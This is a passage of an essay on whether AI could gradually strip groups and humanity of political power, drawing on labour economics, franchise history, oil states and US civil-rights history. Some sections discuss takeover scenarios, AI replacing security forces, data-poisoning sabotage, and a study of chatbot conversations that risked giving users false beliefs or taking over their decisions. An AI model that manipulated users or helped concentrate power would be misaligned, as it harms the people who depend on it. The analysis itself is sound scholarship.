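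Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it mainly to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began to open before AI tools were widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for rising interest rates.

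Researchers disagree about how much AI has hurt recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

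These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who trained as an accountant and now works in a shop is employed, so her loss can show up in earnings data but not in the unemployment rate. The Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to enter office careers, without leaving many of them out of work.

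The typical person displaced by AI so far is therefore closer to a 23-year-old whom the London payroll clerk's office would have trained than to the clerk herself, who is 52. That 23-year-old has no workplace in which to strike, probably belongs to no union and may never find out that the job would have existed. In Young's terms, the people firms did not hire are an aggregate and not yet a social group.

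### Income and bargaining power

Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that the country is on course for its first year with that share below half since records began in 1929.

Employees' share of an economy's income can fall while their pay rises, so a falling share does not prove that workers have become poorer. If total income grows from 100 to 110 while employees' pay grows from 52 to 54.6, employees are 5% better off, but their share drops from 52% to 49.6%. Something like this may be happening, because real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Workers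 can still lose influence in such an economy, since the people who receive the rest of the income have more to spend on lobbying, newspapers and campaigns.

AI is also unlikely to explain most of the decline. Another official measure of labour's share, calculated differently, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, its lowest since 1947. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains behind that fall largely to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall since the pandemic followed the business cycle, and reflected shifts of activity within the economy, in much the same way as earlier falls.

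Some of the fall in labour's share of income is an accounting effect. Many doctors, lawyers and consultants own the firms they work in, and changes in tax law gave them reasons to report their earnings as profit. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites an estimate by economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this accounts for about a third of the decline. A 2026 piece from the technology think tank ITIF, *the false panic over workers declining share of income*, adds that part of the increase in non-labour income went to the government in taxes, not to companies.

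A national total also cannot show which groups lost income, and bargaining power is even harder to measure. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown that workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful, because they are more likely to have several offers. By the same reasoning, workers lose bargaining power when firms stop hiring, even if nobody is dismissed. For example, a clerk with a secure job but no other offers has to accept the hours her manager sets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has hardly adjusted so far, which is consistent with either a loss of bargaining power or no change in it.

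American workers lost much of their bargaining power before AI could have contributed much. About 20% of employees belonged to a union in 1983, and about 10% in 2024. AI may therefore continue an old decline more than it starts a new one, and researchers will find it difficult to separate AI's effect from that of earlier causes.

### Why elites gave workers the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the best-known economic account of how workers won the vote, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. If states listen to workers because they need them, workers should have won political rights as their labour became more valuable, but this account gives more weight to elites' fear.

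Elites could have offered money instead of the vote, but the poor had little reason to trust such an offer. As a simplified example, suppose a revolution would be worth 30 a year to the poor. Elites can pay at most 50 in a year when revolt is possible, and they pay nothing in other years because nothing forces them to. If revolt is possible only one year in ten, the poor get 50 now but an average of 5 a year afterward, so they do better to revolt while they can. The vote solves this problem because it lets the poor tax the rich every year, even when revolt is impossible.

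If revolt is possible in seven years out of ten, concessions average 35 a year and elites can keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this helps explain why Germany, which had a very strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s but became a full democracy much later.

Britain provides some evidence for the role of fear. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that places closer to the riots were more likely to elect pro-reform politicians in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

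So the labourers influenced the state because they had become dangerous, even though machines had made them less necessary. But they gained little themselves. Courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, the Act mainly enfranchised middle-class men, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

Some people preparing for AI have a similar fear. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary and co-founder of RAISE US, warned of "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). RAISE US began with more than $500 million, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Retraining programmes are a modest concession, but they suggest that powerful institutions do not expect to be able to ignore displaced workers.

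Other historians and economists doubt that fear was decisive. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that many members of Britain's elite wanted a wider vote because it would push politicians to spend more on public goods, such as clean water, and less on favours for a few supporters. Dawn Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018) explains women's suffrage mainly by party competition. Politicians supported it when they expected to win the new voters and faced a strong women's movement.

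War also helped extend the vote. Britain gave it to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, when denying it to returning soldiers would have been very hard to defend. The same law excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells for the army, so doing work the country needed did not guarantee a vote.

These explanations have different implications for a group that AI replaces.

| Why elites widened the vote | What happens if AI replaces workers |
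|---|---|
| They feared revolt | Displaced workers may become more threatening, until automated police and soldiers can contain them |
| They needed soldiers | The reason disappears if machines do the fighting |
| They wanted better public services | Little changes, as long as elites still use the same services |
| Parties competed for new voters | Little changes, as long as elections decide who governs |

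Work gives people power only when they are free to withhold it. Planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people, who had no political rights. After emancipation Black men won the vote, but between 1890 and about 1908 Southern states took it away from nearly all of them, although the cotton economy still depended on Black workers. Employers who badly need workers may respond by coercing them, as East Germany did when it built a wall to stop them from leaving.

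Giving people the vote is also easier than taking it back. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2014) found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Young men became much less necessary to its defence, but they kept the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson would predict this, since they argue that the poor valued the vote because it would outlast the threat that won it.

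The comparison is limited because the young men whom armies no longer needed still worked and paid taxes, and no government could have repressed them easily. Acemoglu and Robinson add in their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), that elites may overthrow a democracy if it taxes them heavily and they would lose little by staging a coup. AI could make a coup easier by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

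### Oil and the need for taxpayers

Some governments, called rentier states, already get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on their people's work. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, rentier states should be less democratic.

Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he controlled for income, religion and other differences. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also pay for larger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without drawing its people into the education and specialised jobs that help them organise.

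In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to judging oil's political effects by comparing countries, because the differences between them may be older than the oil industry. Saudi Arabia, for example, has oil and is not a democracy, but it was not a democracy before anyone found the oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and asked whether it became less democratic as its resource income grew. In general, they found that it did not.

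Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's political effect changed partway through the long period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the oil. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy after nationalisation.

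The dispute continues, but both sides' evidence is compatible with the limited claim that state-controlled oil income helps existing autocrats survive. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was democratic before it found oil and remains so. Venezuela is the most worrying exception, although it had been a democracy with large oil revenues for four decades before its institutions began to fail.

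The Gulf monarchies also complicate the idea that political power depends on doing necessary work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do almost all the private-sector work. They can't vote, and their employers or the state can send them home. Citizens are far less necessary to the economy, yet they receive free health care, subsidised housing and well-paid government jobs. They have little formal power over their rulers, but citizenship gives them far more influence and protection than the migrants get from their work.

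### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil analogy to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI can do people's work, companies and governments will earn their money from AI and lose the incentive to invest in people, much as some oil states neglect education and health. They write about ordinary people in general, not any one group.

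"The Intelligence Curse" predicts "pyramid replacement", in which firms replace workers from the bottom up. A firm first stops hiring juniors because AI can do the routine tasks. As AI improves, the firm replaces more senior workers, and eventually managers and executives. The decline in hiring of young workers fits the first step, but it does not show that the second has begun. Employment of experienced workers is steady, and growing in some occupations. These workers may keep their jobs if the skills that people learn only through practice stay difficult to automate.

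The analogy with oil is imperfect because governments often own their country's oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. A government would have to tax those companies, which could respond by threatening to leave or by funding politicians who oppose the tax. Andersen and Ross found the political effects of oil after governments had taken control of the revenue, so private AI profits may not affect a state in the same way. The danger might instead be that the state listens to a few AI companies because it depends on them for money.

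The starting point also differs, because the countries that lead in AI include the United States, a democracy that relies on taxing people. In 2024 the US federal government raised about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% from taxes on corporate profits. A government with that mix of revenue would ruin its own finances if it let most of its people lose their incomes. Drago and Laine's argument would become much more relevant if those proportions began to reverse.

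AI could be worse than oil in two ways. An oil-rich ruler still has to hire police and soldiers, but AI could replace them. AI could also spread to every country at once, whereas people in oil states have been able to look to other countries for allies or refuge.

Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable. They recommend spreading powerful AI widely, so that it makes individuals more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions while people still have economic power. The oil evidence supports the second recommendation, because Norway's institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived.

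### How displaced workers vote

Some workers drop out of politics when they lose their jobs, which is what we would expect if replacing workers directly removed their political power. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. People had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging. The political organisations lost members too. The researchers had expected that unemployment might make people rebellious, but they mostly found resignation.

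Steven Rosenstone reached a similar conclusion about voting. His *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982) found that unemployed Americans were less likely to vote, probably because they were preoccupied with getting by. But *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014), by Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky, found that turnout tends to rise where unemployment does. Turnout in a region can therefore rise even while the people who lost their jobs vote less, because unemployment can bring other people to the polls.

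Unions used to limit that withdrawal from politics. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) studied American "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers avoid paying for the union that represents them. It compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found that after a state passed such a law, turnout fell by 2 to 3 percentage points and the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 points. This is good evidence that weaker unions reduce workers' political influence. AI could have a similar effect if it replaced unionised workers, though many of the young office workers it affects now never had a union.

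Other workers respond to automation by voting for radical parties. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021). They could not simply ask people about their current jobs, because a man who lost his place at a car factory and now drives a taxi would seem unaffected by robots. Instead they estimated what each person would probably have done before robots arrived. In simplified form:

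exposure = (sum over occupations of *p* × *a*) × *r*

Here *p* is the probability that someone of the same age, sex, education and region would have worked in a given occupation in the past, *a* measures how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and *r* is how fast the country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right. This held after the researchers accounted for other explanations, including hostility to immigrants and the effects of global trade. But the measure is a prediction of each person's exposure, so the study does not show how people voted after losing a job to a robot.

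Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020), which followed individuals over time, found that support for right-wing populists grew mainly among routine workers who still had their jobs but saw their social status declining, and less among those who had left such work. The threat of replacement seems to lead people to cast protest votes, while actual replacement is more likely to make them give up on politics.

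Replaced workers still have political influence if they can vote new radical parties into government, but they may not be able to use it to change what happened to them. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) found that Americans whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration. Politicians can satisfy both demands without slowing automation.

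Voters can win a policy meant to help them without getting their jobs back. The American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 are an example, although they responded to foreign competition rather than machines. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) found that the tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, yet people in the protected regions became more likely to vote for Donald Trump. If this happened repeatedly, a group could remain politically important for years while losing control over the decisions that shaped its working life.

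Workers may react differently to AI than they did to robots. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while AI has so far reduced hiring of young people in office jobs, many of whom have degrees. Educated people usually vote more than others, and young people vote less. Neither Anelli and colleagues nor Kurer studied how these two tendencies combine.

### People who keep their influence without working

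Retired people are the clearest example of a group that has political influence without working. Few have an employer to bargain with, and the army doesn't need them. Yet about three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. When the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0.

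Britain's government has also treated pensioners much better than other people it supports. Since 2011 a rule called the triple lock has normally raised the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. From 2016 to 2020 the government froze most working-age benefits.

Andrea Campbell, in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), argues that Social Security helped make older Americans politically powerful. It gave them income, free time and a shared interest in defending the programme, and it increased participation most among those with little other money. The disability insurance recipients in Soss's study likewise kept voting after they stopped working.

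Suppose the payroll clerk never works again. At 52, she claims a benefit that politicians have frozen before, and a model may score her claim for fraud risk. At 67, she will draw a state pension that every large party is afraid to cut. No employer will need her at either age, so her greater influence at 67 must come from how the state classifies her, how many others share her position and whether they vote.

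Pensioners have advantages that displaced workers lack. Many own homes and have savings. Most people expect to grow old, so younger voters have a personal interest in good pensions, and they usually think pensioners have earned their money. Displaced workers would have to build that kind of support, and young people who never got a first job could not point to decades of contributions.

Pensioners show that one group can stop working and keep its influence, but not that everyone could. Their pensions depend on taxes that other people pay from wages, and the governments that seek their votes still need workers. No country has yet had its whole population stop working. The citizens of the Gulf monarchies come closest, and they live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers.

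## Can lost power be won back, and does the loss spread?

Pensioners kept their influence after they stopped working. A group that has lost its influence is worse off, because it has to regain that influence with whatever it has left. Kasirzadeh expects humanity's loss to be permanent, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Critics reply that people seldom let a harmful change continue without resisting it.

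### People push back

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has written the fullest version of this reply, though he writes about society as a whole rather than any one group. He complains that gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and no negative feedback, which dampens one, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. In these scenarios, AI weakens institutions, weak institutions let in more AI, and people look on. He blames technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through.

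Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out how people interpret a technology. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, what the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it. But the public may blame the wrong thing, as American workers at risk from automation did when they turned against trade and immigration.

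Interpretations can then lead people to organise. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI companies, facing "anti-AI radicals" from groups that know AI mainly through lost jobs or lost autonomy. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. This applies less to young people whom firms never hired, because they have no workplace to organise in.

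Countries also differ in their laws and habits, and early choices can last. Britain's Parliament settled a "gauge war" between railway companies in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths with AI, so he doubts that people would lose their influence everywhere at once. However, the railway cases also show that a choice can become very hard to undo, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

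The last omission is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that people think someone is taking away. People who find AI bossy or intrusive may resist it for that reason alone. Others may grow attached to it. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and he thinks such attachments could make some people loyal to AI while others rebel against it.

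Together, these reactions could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by people expecting the technological singularity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI abruptly transforms the world, and the social one could come first. If people feared the technological singularity enough to stop AI development, predicting it would have prevented it. Jedlička reserves the term "social singularity" for reactions strong enough to redirect AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed law would not count.

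Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that they win. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the machines stayed in use. The government sent thousands of soldiers, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged more than a dozen men. The Swing rioters had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The printing press helped reformers challenge the Catholic Church, and Jedlička thinks it plausibly contributed to conflicts that lasted until the Thirty Years' War. Europe did change course, but only after more than a century and terrible suffering.

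Jedlička presents these cases as aids to thought, not forecasts. He concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect resistance to fail. Pressure on one system spreads to the others, and AI could do the work of police and soldiers. Many revolts have succeeded because soldiers would not fire on the crowd, but machines could be built to obey. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss conflict and assume the security forces would stay loyal. The two sides may be describing different periods. Resistance has a fair chance while governments still need people to enforce their orders, and a much worse one afterwards, so a group that waits to see how bad things get may wait too long.

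### Would people notice in time?

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, because they will understand it far better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. If everyone were losing power, everyone would also have an enormous incentive to stop it. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work for later and concentrating now on sudden takeovers. He also expects some correction because people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing. His argument is about humanity as a whole, and a single group's loss would not give everyone the same incentive. In both cases, people would have to notice the loss before they could respond to it.

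Jedlička cites polls by the Pew Research Center (2025) and YouGov (2026), among others, as evidence that the public has mixed feelings about what AI means for jobs, trust and government. He also thinks people increasingly realise that AI's gains and losses will be uneven. But someone can worry a great deal about AI in general without noticing a particular loss, such as a benefits office becoming harder to argue with.

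The evidence on whether people notice how AI affects them is less reassuring. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, two of whom also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, used Claude models to find conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. In one pattern, users asked Claude exactly what to write in romantic messages and when to send them, then came back for the next instruction.

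Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated the risky ones more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted on the AI's advice against their own values, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Risky conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether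 the AI, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

*Who's in Charge?* covers one company's chatbot, looks at each conversation separately and does not compare social groups. It also uses "disempowerment" for something narrower than a loss of influence over institutions. For example, a man who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote and strike. The ratings still weaken Davidson's assumption that people will recognise a gradual loss as it happens.

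### Could AI advisers strengthen weak groups?

AI might also help people resist disempowerment. Davidson thinks many problems of overseeing government could be solved if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes how this might work in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were easy. Bargaining is usually hard because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the deal.

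AI agents could do most of the work of organising a group and bargaining for it. In Krier's example, a factory wants to increase its emissions near a poor neighbourhood. The agents of 10,000 residents almost instantly form a coalition, or "digital union", and name one price for accepting the pollution.

This could be especially useful to people who don't know they share a problem. For example, if the agents of the British claimants over 35 compared decisions, they could discover that the fraud model flags them too often and prepare appeals together. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, add that publicly provided agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits people are owed, which would help people on low incomes most.

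But everyone else will have agents too, and some will have better ones. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between inequality in access to agents, in their quality and in how many each person can run. A benefit claimant might have one free assistant, while a large company runs thousands of expensive ones in parallel. The company could use them to swamp a public consultation with submissions, when the claimant's assistant had sent a single well-written letter. Poorer people may also depend more on their agents because they have fewer alternatives, so a bad agent or an interruption would hurt them more.

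Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents of different quality bargain. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The company also ran versions in which each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent, and for $38 to the same buyer when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

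People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. This was a small, friendly market among colleagues at an AI company, and losing a few dollars on a bicycle is very different from losing political power. But if people cannot tell that their agent lost them $27, they may also not notice when it writes a weak appeal against a benefit decision.

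*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses possible remedies, such as giving everyone a basic agent or certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability, but describes an easy solution as unlikely. It also notes that unequal agents might be better than what people have now, since online platforms already have great power over their users and agents could reduce it. For instance, an agent that searches every shop for its user makes it harder for one platform to steer what that person buys.

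Groups may get better results from AI if they give up control. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. More people preferred an adviser that made recommendations (44%) than a delegate that acted for them (19%). But only the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains, because people with an adviser often changed or ignored its better proposals. A group that lets AI decide might then get less practice at deciding for itself.

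Even a perfect AI agent needs leverage to bargain for its user. Krier's residents can demand money from the factory only if they have a legal right to stop it or something else the factory needs. Agents make it easier to organise a strike, but the strike will fail if nobody needs the strikers. According to Wiblin's summary of the Duvenaud interview, an AI that is perfectly loyal to its user does not protect that user from competition. Krier also acknowledges Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Elites once solved that problem by giving workers the vote. AI advisers could help a group use its rights, but they are a poor substitute for them.

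### Black voters in the American South

Black Southerners lost most of their political influence through law and administration, and regained much of it 75 years later. Black men in the South won the vote after the Civil War, and by 1867 about two-thirds of those eligible in Mississippi had registered. The state's 1890 constitution required voters to pay a poll tax and either read a section of the constitution or explain it when it was read aloud. Local registrars decided who passed. By 1892 fewer than 6% of eligible Black men were registered. Other Southern states followed over the next two decades. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896, about 5,300 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904.

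The rules did not mention race, and in 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's for that reason. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a Black man from Alabama asked the court to put him and others like him on the voter rolls. The court refused, partly because it thought the remedy for a political wrong had to come from the state's people or the political branches of government. Because he could not vote, he lacked the normal way of pressing either to restore his rights. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could similarly lose the means of regaining its power.

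White mobs and paramilitary groups had also attacked Black voters for decades, and in 1898 they overthrew the elected government of Wilmington, North Carolina. But the new voting rules lasted for generations partly because officials could apply them to one applicant at a time.

About 3% of Black adults in the South were registered in 1940. Four things helped to reverse this.

First, about six million Black Southerners moved to the North and West, where they could vote, between 1910 and 1970. By 1948 both parties were competing for their support.

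Black Americans' labour also gave them power. In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of railway sleeping-car porters, threatened a mass march on Washington. President Franklin Roosevelt, who needed the factories to prepare for war, banned racial discrimination in defence industries to prevent the march. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, the mayor asked white women to stop driving their Black maids to work, but some kept doing so because they did not want to go without the maids' help.

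The courts changed too. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled against primaries that admitted only white voters, and by 1952 about 20% of Black adults in the South had registered.

Finally, the movement found allies elsewhere. In March 1965, television viewers across the country saw police beat marchers in Selma, Alabama. That August, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended literacy tests and let federal officials register voters where local officials refused. Black registration in Mississippi rose from 6.7% in 1964 to 59.8% in 1967.

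A man who was 21 when Mississippi adopted its constitution in 1890 would have been 96 when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. Black Mississippians as a group regained the vote, but almost none of those who lost it in 1890 ever got it back. The recovery is not guaranteed to last. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's formula for determining which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules.

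### Which ways back could AI close?

The labour route looks most vulnerable. Roosevelt gave way because he needed factory workers, and white women in Montgomery did so because they needed maids. If machines had done those jobs, Randolph's threat and the boycott would have had less force. The other routes depended partly on this one. Northern factories attracted many of the migrants, and union jobs gave some organisers an income that no Southern employer could take away. One of them was E. D. Nixon, a sleeping-car porter who helped start the Montgomery boycott.

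Migration works only if people can leave and somewhere better will take them. AI could make leaving harder, as in Xinjiang, where the police app treated unauthorised travel as suspicious. It could also make other places less willing to accept newcomers whose work they don't need. If Jedlička is right that countries will use AI very differently, some better destinations should remain.

AI would do less to block the courts as a way to win back power. A court case does not depend on the plaintiff's labour, and AI could make it much cheaper to prepare. Secret or complicated models may make a wrong harder to prove, but courts helped to end both Robodebt and the harshest rules in the Dutch benefits scandal. The greater danger is that a government ignores the ruling, or that judges defer to the government for decades, as they did after 1898.

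Outside allies can help only if they learn what is happening and believe it. Footage from Selma changed opinions because viewers trusted it. A government can more easily dismiss real footage when anyone can fake it. But millions of people now carry cameras, whereas in 1890 most Americans outside Mississippi had no way to see what a registrar there did. Allies also need influence of their own, so they couldn't help if AI weakened every group at the same time.

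### How much recovery matters

A simple model makes it easier to see why the chance of recovery matters so much. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose a group that has influence faces a 10% chance of losing it each decade, and a group without influence has a chance *r* of regaining it. Let *s* be the share of time that the group has influence in the long run. Losses and recoveries must then balance:

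0.1 × *s* = *r* × (1 − *s*), so *s* = *r* / (0.1 + *r*)

| Chance of recovery per decade (*r*) | Average time without influence | Long-run share of time with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 50% |
| 1% | 1,000 years | About 9% |
| 0% | Forever | 0% |

In the first two rows, halving the chance of loss helps exactly as much as doubling the chance of recovery. In the last row, recovery is impossible, so reducing the chance of loss only delays the loss. Even with a 1% chance of loss per decade, the group eventually loses its influence permanently. A society that cannot prevent every loss should therefore care a great deal about preserving at least one way to regain influence.

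The 75 years in Mississippi would not be surprising if *r* were 10%, but one case is not enough to estimate *r*. The model also assumes that *r* is the same in every decade. *r* might fall the longer a group is out of power, as its organisations dissolve and its members forget how they used to win. It might also fall for everyone as AI replaces more workers, in which case recovery will be harder than past cases would lead us to expect.

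### From one group to everyone

A group's loss of power matters to the arguments about humanity mainly if it spreads. It could spread in at least three ways, and the South provides some evidence on each.

Governments may test tools on people who cannot object and then use them more widely, as they have often done. Police in colonial Bengal adopted fingerprinting in the 1890s, and Scotland Yard followed in 1901. Chinese firms that sold facial recognition to local police later became more likely to export. In the American South, poll taxes and literacy tests kept many poor white people from voting as well as Black people, and others stopped voting once the same party always won. Turnout in Southern presidential elections fell from over 60% in the 1880s to about 30% in 1904. Black people made up roughly a third of the population, so their exclusion alone cannot explain the fall.

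The history is good evidence that tools spread, but weaker evidence that disempowerment spreads with them. Scotland Yard's fingerprint files did not reduce Londoners to the status of colonial subjects. Stronger groups can also resist a tool when it reaches them, and some tools do not spread. Australia, for example, closed Robodebt without extending it beyond people who had received benefits.

A group's loss can also deprive others of an ally. In North Carolina in the 1890s, Black Republicans and mostly white Populist farmers together won control of the state legislature. After the state disenfranchised Black voters, the farmers could not rebuild that majority. The effects reached other states too. Ira Katznelson argues in *Fear Itself* (2013) that Southern members of Congress, kept in office by small, almost entirely white electorates, used their power to weaken labour law. Most Southern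 Democrats voted for the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which confirmed that states could pass the right-to-work laws that later reduced turnout.

There is fairly good evidence that one group's loss of power can weaken others, even far away and decades later. It is less certain that losses caused by AI would spread this way. Some groups gain when another loses, as customers do when automation makes a service cheaper, and a visible injustice can bring allies together, as it did after Selma. Payroll clerks' loss of power may also weaken other groups less than Black voters' did, because clerks have seldom acted as a political bloc that others relied on.

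The third possibility is that power concentrates. As each group loses influence, fewer people make the decisions, and they can more easily exclude the next group. V. O. Key's *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949) found that one-party rule in the South tended to favour the wealthy, because poorer voters had no lasting organisation to represent them. Davidson, who doubts that aligned AI would disempower all humans, finds this version much more convincing. Owners and officials could gain power this way without planning it, simply by letting competition and cultural change continue while everyone else lost influence.

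This could disempower most of the world's population, but it would not by itself disempower humanity, because the people at the top would still be in charge. Davidson expects them to act before they lose control, but they might choose badly. A ruler could accept an arrangement that guaranteed wealth and power for a hundred years and left everything to AI systems afterwards, and rivals might feel forced to accept similar terms to keep up. No historical case can test whether the people at the top would lose power to AI systems, because whenever a group has lost power, other people have gained it.

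## Does slow loss fit the definitions of existential catastrophe?

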